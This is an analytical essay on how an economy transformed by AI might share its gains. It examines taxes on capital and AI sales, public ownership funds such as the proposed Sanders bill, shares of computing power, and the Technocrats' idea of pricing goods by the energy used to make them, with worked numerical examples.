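Owners of capital can leave more easily than workers. Fortune (2026) reported in April that, by some estimates, more than $1 trillion of billionaires' wealth had already left California ahead of a proposed ballot measure to tax it. A national tax is harder to escape than a state tax, especially for Americans, who owe federal income tax wherever they live. Vinod Khosla wants the federal government to tax capital more heavily and exempt people who earn less than $100,000.

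National governments still have to worry that companies will build their next data center wherever taxes are lower and power is available, even though a finished one is hard to move. Growiec and colleagues cite Benzell and Ye's *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (2024), a simulation of the world economy, to warn that owners would have an incentive to move capital abroad unless countries coordinated their taxes. *AI 2040* depends on an agreement between the United States and China, which would itself be hard to reach.

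A country acting alone can tax sales to its residents instead of the machines, because a company can train its model anywhere but can't move its customers. This is the best argument for the token tax and for other levies on digital services. These taxes also invite retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed its technology companies in this way. They suggest that countries act in groups, as the European Union did with its privacy and AI laws. They would also exempt small firms and delay the tax until AI profits became very large, to keep AI companies from relocating.

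An AI company can move its profits abroad on paper more easily than it can move its chips. Suppose its British branch earns £100, spends £70 on running costs and pays its foreign parent £28 for the right to use the model. Its taxable profit is £2, and a 25% profits tax collects 50p. If Britain's existing 2% tax on digital services applied to the same sales, it would collect £2. The weakness of a tax on revenue is that a company would owe it even when making a loss.

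Companies can also disguise what they earn. If a government taxes AI software but not hardware, a firm that sells both can charge less for the software and more for the hardware. Growiec and colleagues point out that owners can manipulate the price of AI services more easily than the rental price of machines. A broad tax on capital gives companies less to gain from relabeling their income, though they could still understate the value of their capital.

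The objection about investment applies most strongly to the tax that Growiec and colleagues favor. If hardware limits growth, taxing it slows the investment the economy most needs. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax rents, since companies would still invest if they kept only the normal return. In theory, a cash-flow tax falls only on rents. The company deducts the whole cost of a machine in the year it buys it, and then pays tax on everything the machine earns.

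Suppose the tax rate is 50% and the normal return is 10%. A company that spends $100 on chips saves $50 in tax on its other income, so it puts in only $50 of its own. If the chips bring in $110 a year later, the company pays $55 in tax and keeps $55, which is still a 10% return. If they bring in $200, the company and the government each get $100 for the $50 they put in. The investment remains worthwhile, and the government collects half of any rent.

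Such a tax must treat gains and losses equally, which Korinek and Lockwood consider hard to do in practice. A company with no other income gets no benefit from a deduction unless the government pays it in cash, so the Treasury would have to pay AI companies that were losing money. Rents are also difficult to recognize. If nine ventures fail and the tenth earns ten times its cost, the tenth looks very profitable, although investors who backed all ten equally have only recovered their money. Growiec and colleagues speculate that owners would have less reason to hide or move capital under universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of the capital itself.

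## The case for giving everyone a share of capital or computing power

Universal basic capital (UBC) would give everyone an equal, inalienable share in productive capital and pay them part of its returns. If a company earns $10 billion a year and pays all of it to shareholders, a public fund with a quarter of the shares receives $2.5 billion, the same amount a 25% tax on profits would raise. But the company can cut its tax bill by booking profits in Ireland, whereas the fund owns a quarter of the profits wherever the company books them. Parliament can also lower a tax rate in any budget, while closing the fund would mean selling or giving away something that every voter owns.

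Growiec and colleagues add that payments from a fund grow automatically with the capital stock, so raising them doesn't require a political fight. UBC is also the only policy in their survey that changes who owns capital as well as who receives the income. A government would still have to raise taxes, though. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the state's solvency depends on whether it taxes enough, regardless of who owns the machines, and states that do tax enough can build up a fund from their surpluses.

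### Getting the shares and keeping them

In 2025, Mark Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, proposed a plan that would require large firms to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. According to Growiec and colleagues, the plan could base each firm's contribution on its domestic sales, so a firm would gain little by moving its headquarters abroad.

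Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a slower levy, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. A government could also buy shares on the stock market, but it would have to pay full price.

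Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings, or UBC would stop reducing inequality. Suppose a share pays $2,000 a year for life. A tenant facing eviction might sell it for $10,000, and the buyer would recover the price in five years. After enough such sales, ownership would be concentrated again. Russia gave its citizens tradable privatization vouchers in 1992, and many who were short of cash sold them cheaply to managers and financiers.

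John Roemer designed a way around this in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). In his coupon economy, every adult receives the same number of coupons, which can buy only company shares, mostly through mutual funds. Shares are priced in coupons, and nobody can buy or sell them for cash. Someone who loses faith in a carmaker can exchange its shares for a bakery's, so share prices still show which companies investors trust. Shareholders receive dividends in ordinary money, and their shares return to the state when they die.

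A ban on selling stops holders from using their shares to pay for an operation or open a shop. The ban also has to cover loans secured on future dividends, since a lender who collects the dividends for thirty years has in effect bought the share.

### Insurance against not knowing

Korinek and Lockwood define UBC more narrowly, as a wide distribution of shares in AI companies, and argue that it would insure people against uncertainty about how far AI will advance. For example, a worker might earn a wage of $50,000 a year. If AI stalls, the wage stays the same and the worker's share pays $500 a year. If AI takes over most work, the wage falls to $10,000 but the share pays $30,000. The worker's total income is then $50,500 in the first case and $40,000 in the second, and nobody has to predict which will happen.

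People need to own the shares before they know whether AI will succeed, just as they need to buy fire insurance before a fire. Once AI has clearly succeeded, share prices will have risen, and the government will have to pay much more for the shares or take much more from their owners. The fund also has to own whatever earns the money. If most of the income goes to the owners of hardware, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a fund that holds only software companies could miss that income.

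### What the proposals of 2026 commit anyone to

American politicians and AI companies made many proposals for public ownership in 2026, but few are binding. The most detailed is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18. Under the bill, a company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from large AI models, data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics would pay a tax in new shares until a public fund held half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. It would pay no cash, but each existing share would represent half as much of the company. If the company later issued shares to its staff, it would owe the fund an equal number.

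Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its holdings, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Large technology companies usually pay out less than 1% of their market value. At that rate, each American would receive about $200 at most. When asked what would happen if the companies made no profit, Sanders replied, "We will see what happens," according to Fortune (2026).

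The bill would not guarantee anyone a check even if it passed. Congress would have to decide each payment, and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead. Fortune considers the bill unlikely to become law. Public opinion may not be the main obstacle, because a survey found that 69% of Americans support making AI companies hand over half their stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

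OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) calls for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, but leaves open who would pay for it. The paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI promised only to collect comments, hold discussions, and offer research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

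By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes the plan as a donation of 1% to 5%. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $7 a year.

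*US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that senior administration officials were also exploring stakes in leading AI companies, and President Trump has mused about something similar (Chalfant, *Debatable*, 2026). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in May that tells state agencies to explore "universal basic capital concepts". *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (California Governor's Office, 2026) announces studies, a dashboard and training plans, but no fund. A month later Newsom called for a national fund with a major stake in the AI economy but gave few details (Broadband Breakfast, *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details*, 2026).

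### A slice of compute

Altman has also suggested sharing the computing power itself. In 2024 he wondered on a podcast whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than UBI. Everyone would get a share of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot noted that he never gave further details. He returned to the idea in an interview on April 30, 2026 (date from Asia Business Daily, *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*). He said he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once had, and now favored collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else" (quoted in Weeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*).

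A universal share of compute resembles the Technocrats' energy certificate because both give everyone an equal claim on a physical resource that industry needs, though the two would work very differently.

| | Energy certificate | Compute share |
|---|---|---|
| What people share | The energy budgeted for consumer goods | Processing time on AI chips |
| Can the holder sell it? | No | Yes |
| What it buys | Any consumer good, at its energy cost | AI services; for anything else, the holder must sell it first |
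| Can the holder save it? | No, it expires after two years | No, an idle hour on a chip is gone |
| If the resource becomes plentiful | Each adult can buy more goods | A fixed number of hours sells for less |

Suppose the government gives each adult 1,000 hours a year on an AI chip. An hour sells for $2 at first, and the price halves every year. The last two columns show what would happen if each adult instead received a fixed percentage of all chip time, and the total tripled every year.

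| Year | Price per hour | Value of 1,000 hours | Hours in a fixed percentage | Value of those hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2,000 | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $0.50 | $500 | 9,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $0.25 | $250 | 27,000 | $6,750 |
| 5 | $0.125 | $125 | 81,000 | $10,125 |

In the fifth year, 1,000 hours still provide at least as much computing as in the first. A student who uses them for tutoring has lost nothing, but someone who sells them to pay rent has lost 94% of the income. The holder could use the chip to earn money instead of selling its time, but where anyone can rent the same chip for 12.5 cents an hour, competition will push the earnings from routine work down to about that level. The percentage share gains value here only because capacity grows faster than the price falls. If capacity doubled each year, it would stay worth $2,000,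 and with slower growth it would lose value too. Altman's "slice" could mean either a quantity or a percentage, and the choice would greatly affect how much income it provides.

Under the Technocrats' plan, more energy would have made people richer. If new power stations had doubled the energy left for consumer goods, every adult's balance would have doubled while a pair of shoes still cost 20 kilowatt-hours. Each adult could then have bought twice as many shoes, as long as the factories could make them. The planners would have fixed the price of shoes in energy, whereas someone who holds a share of computing power has to accept whatever the market pays for it.

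A fixed quantity of compute would also be poor insurance for workers. If the price of compute sets wages, as in Restrepo's model, a worker's labor and compute would lose value together. A share in a company that uses compute to make medicines might gain value when compute gets cheaper.

Weeks warns that private safety nets of this kind could replace democratic citizenship with "corporate dependency". People with a claim on one company's model would rely on that company to keep the model running and useful. The right to resell offers some protection, but only while others want to use the model.

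### Risk, votes and compensation

A fund made up only of AI companies concentrates its risk in one industry. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as an owner to insure them against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and would have more reason to if every voter owned part of it.

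Sanders argues that the public can't lose money on shares it gets for free. It's true that households would have paid nothing for the shares, but those that relied on $1,000 a year from them would still suffer if the payment fell to $300. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind public funds like Norway's and Alaska's. One difference is that an AI company's engineers can leave, while oil stays in the ground whoever owns it.

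Spreading the fund across the whole economy, as Garman's plan would, reduces these risks. A broad fund also helps if AI companies face more competition. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, warns that opening concentrated AI markets may shrink the profits available to share unless the public has some other claim. Because it would also own shares in the firms that buy AI, a broad fund would gain when AI got cheaper, at least until competition forced those firms to pass the savings on to customers.

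The fund also needs someone to vote its shares. Sanders would give this job to a commission of seven people, no more than four from one party, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. The commission would appoint directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as financial solvency. Other shareholders could not sue these directors for putting those goals ahead of profit. American Action Forum objects that government-appointed directors would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. In the fund's defense, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends".

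Nonvoting shares would provide income without political control, but private owners could then divert profits into high salaries or deals with their own firms, and the public could not vote against it. A commission that controls several rival companies might also coordinate them. The bill forbids this, but the ban would be hard to enforce when the same seven people appoint directors to all the companies and see all their plans.

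Founders and investors would receive nothing for the half they gave up. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property but not when it collects a tax, which may be why the bill is written as a tax, though courts might not accept that label. Paying full price would use up most of the benefit. If the Treasury borrowed $7 trillion at 4% to buy the shares, interest would cost $280 billion a year, leaving $70 billion of a $350 billion payout, or about $200 a person. Sanders's moral argument for paying nothing is that AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, art and conversations without paying for them. That is a reason for the public to have a claim on the companies, but not for the claim to be half, or for a maker of robots to owe as much as a company that copied novels.

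A one-time transfer of existing shares need not discourage future investment if investors believe it will not happen again. But Sanders's levy also applies to new shares. Suppose a company raises $100 from private investors for chips that add $150 to its value. It must match the new shares with an equal number for the fund, which therefore gets half of the added value. Private owners have put in $100 and gained $75, so they would turn down an investment worth $50 more than it costs. If the company paid for the chips out of its profits, the fund would bear half the cost, and private owners would gain from the investment. The levy would therefore fall hardest on young companies with no profits to reinvest. Congress could fix this by having the fund pay for its half of any new shares, but then the public could lose money.

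## Can energy measure cost once labor is cheap?

Taxes, public funds and dividends would all leave prices to the market. The Technocrats wanted to replace market prices with prices based on the energy used to produce each good. Most economists thought this could not work, but they were writing when wages were the largest cost in almost every industry, and energy accounting barely counts skilled work. The best reason to reconsider the idea is that if AI makes labor nearly free, the largest cost that energy accounting misses will shrink.

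### Adding up the energy in a good

A steelworks can measure its energy use from its own meters and fuel bills. The *embodied energy* of its steel also includes the energy that other firms used to mine the ore, make the furnace linings and haul both to the works. The handbook *Net Energy Analysis* explains how to trace this energy. An analyst lists the plant's inputs, adds up the fuels, then does the same for the plants that supplied the other inputs, and so on back along the supply chain.

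The chain never ends, because steelworks use steel. Suppose making a unit of steel takes 8 units of energy directly and wears out 0.2 units of steel in rollers and tools. Making that 0.2 takes another 1.6 units of energy and 0.04 units of steel, which takes 0.32 units of energy, and so on. The total approaches 10, which is also the solution to s = 8 + 0.2s, where s is the embodied energy of a unit of steel. If a unit of food takes 3 units of energy directly and 0.1 units of steel for tractors and cans, its embodied energy is 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.

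With thousands of goods, analysts do the same sum with matrices. They put the direct energy for each good in a row, e, and the goods that each good uses up in a table, A. The embodied energies, ε, must satisfy ε = e + εA, so

ε = e(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. For steel and food, e is (8, 3) and ε is (10, 4). Wassily Leontief published the first such input-output table for the American economy in 1936, two years after the Technocrats' textbook came out.

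### When prices would follow these numbers

Suppose energy costs $1 a unit and the two industries need nothing else that is scarce. Competition then brings the price of steel to $10 and food to $4. If steel sold for $12, somebody would build another mill, and if it sold for $9, mills would close. If steel furniture became fashionable, mills would make more steel and sell it at the same price.

Energy can measure cost only under four conditions. It must be the only scarce *primary input*, meaning an input that production needs but does not produce. Returns to scale must be constant, so that doubling every input doubles output. Each process must make only one product, and there must be no interest charges.

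Cases that violate the last three are easy to find. Suppose a town's first 1,000 barrels of water a day take 2 units of energy each to pump, and the next 1,000, from deeper wells, take 6. A planner who charges the average of 4 encourages people to use water that takes 6 to pump. A refinery makes gasoline and asphalt from the same barrel of oil, and no meter can show how much of the refinery's energy belongs to the asphalt. Vodka and whisky might each take 10 units a bottle, but the distiller sells the vodka next week and the whisky in ten years. At 7% interest, the whisky has to sell for almost twice as much.

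Someone also has to decide what counts as a unit of energy. A typical coal-fired power station uses about three units of heat to make one of electricity, and nobody turns the electricity back into coal. *Energy and Economic Theory* points out that two forms of energy sell for similar prices only if converting one into the other wastes little. An accountant can allow for the waste by counting the energy in the coal instead of the electricity. But a solar panel burns no fuel and turns only about a fifth of the sunlight that hits it into electricity, so the figure for solar power is about five times higher if the accountant counts the sunlight instead of the electricity.

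### A metal that runs short

The condition about scarcity matters most. Suppose two metals each take 10 units of energy per piece to mine and refine. Ore for the first is plentiful, but the mines can supply only 100 pieces of the second each month. At a price of 10, 300 people want a piece of the second metal, but only 100 of them would still buy at 35. A market seller therefore charges 35, of which 25 is rent on the ore. If the price is set by energy use, it stays at 10, and 200 people go without, chosen by a queue, a lottery or an official.

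The lakeside cabins raised the same problem, but with metals it also affects factories' decisions. Suppose a pump maker could switch to the plentiful metal by using 2 more units of energy per pump, while a maker of surgical implants has no substitute. At a price of 35 for the scarce metal, the pump maker would switch. Energy accounts would show the switch as a waste of 2 units per pump, so an engineer trying to avoid waste would keep using the scarce metal that the implant maker needs.

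A defender of energy prices could reply that a shortage of ore is really a shortage of energy, because ordinary rock contains traces of most metals. The reply is partly right. If extracting a piece of metal from ordinary rock took 60 units of energy, nobody would pay more than 60 for it, however rich the buyers were. Cheap energy would strengthen the reply by lowering this ceiling. But between 10 and 60 units, the price would still depend on how much good ore there is and how many people want the metal.

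The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen did more than almost anyone to bring the physics of energy into economics, yet he rejected energy as a measure of value. In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (1979), he attacked the "energetic dogma", the view that only energy matters, which the energy crisis of the 1970s had revived. He replied that "matter matters, too". Tires and coins, for example, wear away into dust too thinly spread to collect. Critics have disputed his stronger claim that complete recycling is impossible however much energy is available, but a planner only needs to know that complete recycling is expensive today.

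He also pointed out in an earlier book that some things, such as poisonous mushrooms, contain usable energy but are of no use to anyone. He knew what an energy theory would have to assume. In 1951 he and Paul Samuelson had separately proved that relative prices depend only on technology, and not on what people want, when there is a single primary input (labor, in their theorem) and the conditions on scale and joint products hold.

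### Planning without market prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had raised a broader objection in 1920. He asked how a socialist government would decide whether to build a railroad. The railroad would use iron, coal, machines and many kinds of work, but it would save other resources. In a market, builders can compare what it uses with what it saves because both have prices. Without a common unit, Mises argued, planners could not tell whether the railroad was worth building.

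Mises objected to using hours of labor as a common unit of cost, and his objection also applies to energy. Suppose two goods each take 10 units of energy to make, including 1 unit to extract each piece of a scarce material they contain. The first good contains two pieces of the material, and the second contains one. Accounts kept in energy would record the goods as equally costly, although making the first leaves less of the material for everyone else.

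In 1832, Robert Owen tried basing prices on labor at an exchange in London. People who brought in goods received notes for the hours of work in them, which they could spend on other people's goods. Traders quickly took whatever was cheaper than in the shops, the rest piled up, and the exchange closed in 1834. In 1933, the literary quarterly VQR reviewed five books on technocracy and described Scott's energy unit as a revival of Owen's idea.

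The reviewer also thought that an energy currency would lose value against goods as engineers found new sources of power and better methods, and that Scott canceled it at short intervals because he knew this. The reviewer was right about new sources of power, which would make energy cheaper in a market, but wrong about better methods. Under the certificate's pricing rule, a good made with less energy costs fewer units, so better methods would make the currency buy more. Either way, what a kilowatt-hour buys can change from year to year even though it is a fixed amount of energy.

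Friedrich Hayek explained in 1945 how prices guide the use of scarce goods in a way that a central record cannot easily replace. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economize, although most of them never learn why. The Technocrats' daily records of purchases would have shown how much tin people took at a fixed price, but not which users could most easily have managed with less, which planners need to know when there is not enough.

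The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in the 1930s by suggesting that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a way to calculate how much an extra unit of each scarce input would be worth to a plan. For the scarce metal, such a calculation might add 25 to the energy cost of 10, giving a price of 35. An AI with good enough information could probably do these calculations for a whole economy, although it would still have to learn what people want and what each factory could do differently. Planners could state the resulting prices in kilowatt-hours, just as they could in dollars, but the Technocrats claimed that energy should *determine* prices, and neither Lange's method nor Kantorovich's supports that claim.

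Temple, whose real name was Hal Draper, turned this into a dilemma. If industry can make enough bread for everybody, nobody needs to ration it, by energy certificates or anything else. If television sets and hand-designed violins are still scarce, the reasons include shortages of machinery, raw materials and particular kinds of labor as well as energy, and an inflexible energy price makes those shortages harder to deal with. In his example, a hand-sewn dress might take less energy to make than a factory dress, but pricing it lower would not make women value it less.

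Temple's dilemma leaves out the case in which energy is scarce and everything else is plentiful. People would then need rationing, and energy would be the right thing to ration. A space station with ample supplies and a failing solar panel might be in that position for a while. How well energy rationing would suit an AI economy depends on how close that economy would come to the same position.

Even critics of energy prices have reason to keep energy accounts, because these can reveal mistakes that prices hide. Suppose a subsidized plant uses 12 units of fuel to make 10 units of a substitute fuel. The plant may be profitable with the subsidy, but energy accounts would show that it reduces the country's fuel supply.

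### Energy and prices in 87 industries

Robert Costanza made the most serious attempt to test an energy theory of value, as a doctoral student at the University of Florida. He thought energy was the only primary input and that economists had missed this. His reasons were that wages, profits and rent all come from things that need energy to exist, and that only energy enters the planet from outside in any quantity. This may hold for the Earth over millions of years, but it is much less helpful to a mining company, because new ore deposits form too slowly to replace the ones it uses up.

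Costanza used input-output tables that divided the American economy into 87 sectors and compared each sector's embodied energy with the dollar value of its output. He treated households as an industry that buys food, cars and housing and sells labor, so the energy embodied in what workers consume counted toward the energy embodied in what they produce. He treated government the same way and added energy from the sun. He reported R² values of 0.85 to 0.98, meaning that a straight line accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in output. When he left out solar energy and the energy embodied in labor and government, he found almost no correlation. In *Toward a sustainable and desirable future*, Costanza recalls that the journal *Science* rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers, and published it in 1980 only after he and the economist Herman Daly protested.

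Critics suspected that the method guaranteed the result. Every industry buys a lot of labor, so counting the energy embodied in labor makes industries' inputs more alike, and might do the same to the energy embodied in each dollar of output. One of these critics, Robert Herendeen, then worked with Costanza to test this. In *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (1984), they replaced the real labor data for 1967 with invented patterns to see whether any large amount of labor would produce the same fit.

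| How the model assigned labor to industries | R² | Spread of energy per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| No labor | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Actual labor payments | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| In proportion to value added | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| In proportion to total inputs | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Reversed, so that labor-heavy industries got little | 0.01 | 1.22 |

The spread is the standard deviation divided by the average, so it would be zero if every dollar of output embodied the same amount of energy. The reversed pattern made the fit much worse, which shows that adding labor does not automatically improve the fit and so answers that specific criticism.

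The method is still circular in another way. Value added is what an industry earns beyond its purchases from other industries, so it is already a large part of the price of its product. Assigning labor by value added produced nearly as good a fit as the real data, which suggests that much of the improvement came from including dollar values in the energy figures. The model also gives every dollar of wages the same embodied energy, so a surgeon who earns ten times as much as a porter counts as ten times as much energy. The energy figures therefore include the market's valuation of surgery before anyone compares them with prices. The Technocrats could not have used this method, because they would have had no wages to put in the table.

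The high R² is also partly due to industry size. Large industries sell more and use more of everything, so their sales would correlate with almost any input. Energy per dollar is a harder test, and its spread of 0.64 is wide. In the 1967 figures, a dollar of chemicals embodied about 347,000 British thermal units (Btu) and a dollar of real estate about 31,000, an elevenfold difference. One would expect energy to predict real estate prices poorly, because so much of the price is rent on the site.

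Herendeen had also proved that for energy per dollar to be the same everywhere, each industry's direct energy use has to be proportional to the income left after the model counts labor and government as inputs. In these tables, that is income from property. So the fit partly reflects that industries with heavy plant tended both to burn a lot of fuel and to pay a lot to their owners. That described steel and railroads reasonably well in 1967, but it describes a software company poorly. An economy that pays mostly for property could therefore fit better or worse than the old one, depending on which property earns the money.

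Lavine and Butler (1982) reported even closer fits in *Use of Embodied Energy Values to Price Environmental Factors*. They found that embodied sunlight might explain 92% to 99% of the variation in value across 87 sectors, and 95% to 99% of the variation over time from 1929 to 1976. The second result is weaker than it looks, because two quantities that both grow for half a century will usually correlate. *Relationships among the energy, emergy, and money flows of the United States* finds that energy use per dollar of real output fell after 1996 while output kept growing, so a country that measured its output in energy would have missed much of that growth.

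Costanza and Herendeen did not expect their result to hold for individual transactions, but a store needs a price for one pair of shoes. They compared the result to the gas laws, which describe large numbers of molecules but not a single one. Costanza later decided that "energy cost" was a more accurate term than "energy value", and that neither embodied energy nor national income fully measures what contributes to human well-being.

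### What is left when wages fall

The formula for embodied energy works equally well for labor. In *Technocracy*, the British socialist Edgar Hardcastle (1933) found the Technocrats making the same mistake about flour mills that Scott made about his road-building machine. He quotes their claim that a worker in a Minneapolis mill produced 30,000 barrels a day, against 1.5 for a miller in ancient Athens, but that claim left out everyone who built and supplied the mill. The Technocrats' own figures for American factories showed production up by 36% and employment down by 6% between 1920 and 1929, so output per worker rose by about 45%, far less than the mill comparison suggested.

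Adding embodied labor to the steel and food example shows what cheap labor would change. Suppose a unit of steel takes one hour of direct labor and a unit of food takes two. Making each also uses up some steel, and counting the labor in that steel brings the totals to 1.25 hours for steel and 2.125 for food. If energy still costs $1 a unit and nothing else is scarce, prices are as follows.

| Cost of an hour of work | Price of steel | Price of food | Steel price ÷ food price |
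|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $35.00 | $46.50 | 0.75 |
| $2 | $12.50 | $8.25 | 1.5 |
| $0.20 | $10.25 | $4.43 | 2.3 |

Based on energy alone, steel should cost 2.5 times as much as food. When labor costs $20 an hour, this estimate doesn't correctly predict which of the two costs more. At 20 cents an hour, it is within a tenth of the correct ratio. Energy therefore predicts relative costs better as labor gets cheaper, provided that the machines doing the work add no other large costs.

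At present, energy is a small part of the cost of AI. An AI chip that rents for $2 an hour might draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is about 10 cents an hour, or 5% of the rent. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that energy made up 2% to 6% of the cost of developing the most expensive models, with most of the rest going to staff and hardware. The energy used to make the chip adds little. Even if making one took 5,000 kilowatt-hours, the electricity would cost $350, while the chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has in recent years kept more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to have its products made. That margin pays for research and rewards Nvidia's lead over its rivals, and energy use doesn't measure either.

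A supporter of the theory can answer that this is temporary, because rivals will eventually copy the chips, and robots will build both the factories and more robots. If labor costs and monopoly profits both disappear, the cost of each machine can be traced back to energy and raw materials alone. This is the strongest argument that cheap labor will make energy a good measure of cost, and it may well hold for a fully automated economy that has stopped growing.

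In a fast-growing economy, Growiec and colleagues expect hardware to be the bottleneck. As long as buyers want more machines than factories can build, a machine earns more than its energy cost. Rapid growth would also raise interest rates, making the condition that nobody charges interest less realistic than it is now. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect interest rates under full automation to be "many times higher than 5%".

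Solar power shows how much interest can affect cost. Suppose a panel costs $1,000 to install and produces 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year for 25 years. To cover that cost, its electricity has to sell for 2 cents a kilowatt-hour with no interest, 4.3 cents at 7% interest, and 15 cents at 30%. The panel's embodied energy is the same at every rate. If interest rates rose, whisky, forests and anything else that ties up money for years would become more expensive relative to goods that factories can make in a day, but energy accounts would not show the change.

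The panel also questions whether energy is a primary input at all. Sunlight is primary, but it is free. People pay for the equipment that turns it into electricity, which makes solar electricity a manufactured product, much like steel. Trammell notes that the median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. That much land could hold a solar farm of roughly 60 megawatts, costing $60 million or more, so the land would account for less than 1% of the cost.

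If energy were the only scarce primary input and nobody charged interest, the owners of energy would receive all of national income. Today, land, minerals and fuels together earn only about 5% of the world's income. Trammell expects that share to rise, presumably to 100%, if solar panels and robot factories one day fill the world, but it may stay low for a long time first. Even at 100%, some of that income would go to the owners of ore and good sites. Musk's phrase "wattage and tonnage" also refers to two scarce things, while the theory assumes that energy is the only one.

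### What falling AI prices show

The price of machine thinking has fallen far faster than the price of energy. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall at 5- to 10-fold. Estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

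The energy used for each answer has fallen too, so this does not prove that energy doesn't govern the price of AI, even though electricity bills did not fall 13-fold. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a model that could score 75% on a difficult science exam for 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. If electricity was 5% of the original cost, it came to 1.5 cents, nearly 40 times the entire later price. Unless the later model sells for less than its electricity costs, or its electricity was far cheaper, energy per answer must have fallen by at least roughly the same factor.

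The total price fell by a factor of 750, so energy's share of it could be anywhere from 5%, if energy use fell just as fast, to nearly 100%. The price figures alone are not enough to determine the share.

The speed of the fall would also make energy accounts hard to keep. If energy per answer fell 13-fold a year, a figure correct at the start of the Technocrats' two-year budget would be about 170 times too high by the end. Updating that figure every day, as they planned to do with sales of shoes, would not be enough, because AI would be an input to nearly everything and so nearly every entry in A would be changing too. The US government publishes detailed input-output tables only about every five years, with a lag of several years.

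### Evidence that would settle it

Energy shocks are the most direct test. If energy makes up 5% of a good's full cost and the price of energy doubles, the good should eventually become about 5% more expensive. If energy were the only cost in the economy, every price would double. Economists could measure how much the price of each product responds after each jump in the price of fuel or power. If automation is making the energy theory true, the response should grow as the labor share falls, with the largest increases in the most automated industries.

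Researchers could also avoid the main weakness of Costanza's comparison by repeating it with inputs measured in tons, kilowatt-hours and hours instead of dollars, and for individual products instead of whole industries. An hour of a surgeon's or a porter's work would then count only the energy that person used. If the elevenfold gap between chemicals and real estate shrank as wages fell, that would strongly support the theory. If it widened, rent would be replacing wages, and an energy price would be further from the true cost than before.

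Some gaps between price and energy cost will appear under any theory because factories take time to build, so the useful evidence is how long the gaps last. If chips still sell for many times their energy cost after several competent firms have been making them for a decade, something other than energy is scarce. AI companies could make such gaps easier to measure by publishing the electricity used per answer along with the price.

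A company with a largely automated factory could test the rule by running two production lines that make the same goods for a year. One line would choose its materials by embodied energy and the other by market price. Besides comparing their bills, the company should record how often each line ordered something that its suppliers could not deliver, since the line that follows market prices ought to spend less in any case. If energy were close to the only scarce input, the two lines would choose nearly the same materials.

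## Should income expire and be impossible to save or transfer?

A government could leave prices to the market and still pay people in claims that expire and that nobody can save, lend or give away. The Technocrats expected these rules to prevent hoarding and debt, to stop anyone from buying power over others, and to keep demand in line with production. But few people need the same amount every year, a deadline may encourage waste, and a ban on transfers may only lead people to make them in secret. No country has paid everyone's whole income this way, though several have issued claims with one or two of these features, nearly always on top of wages.

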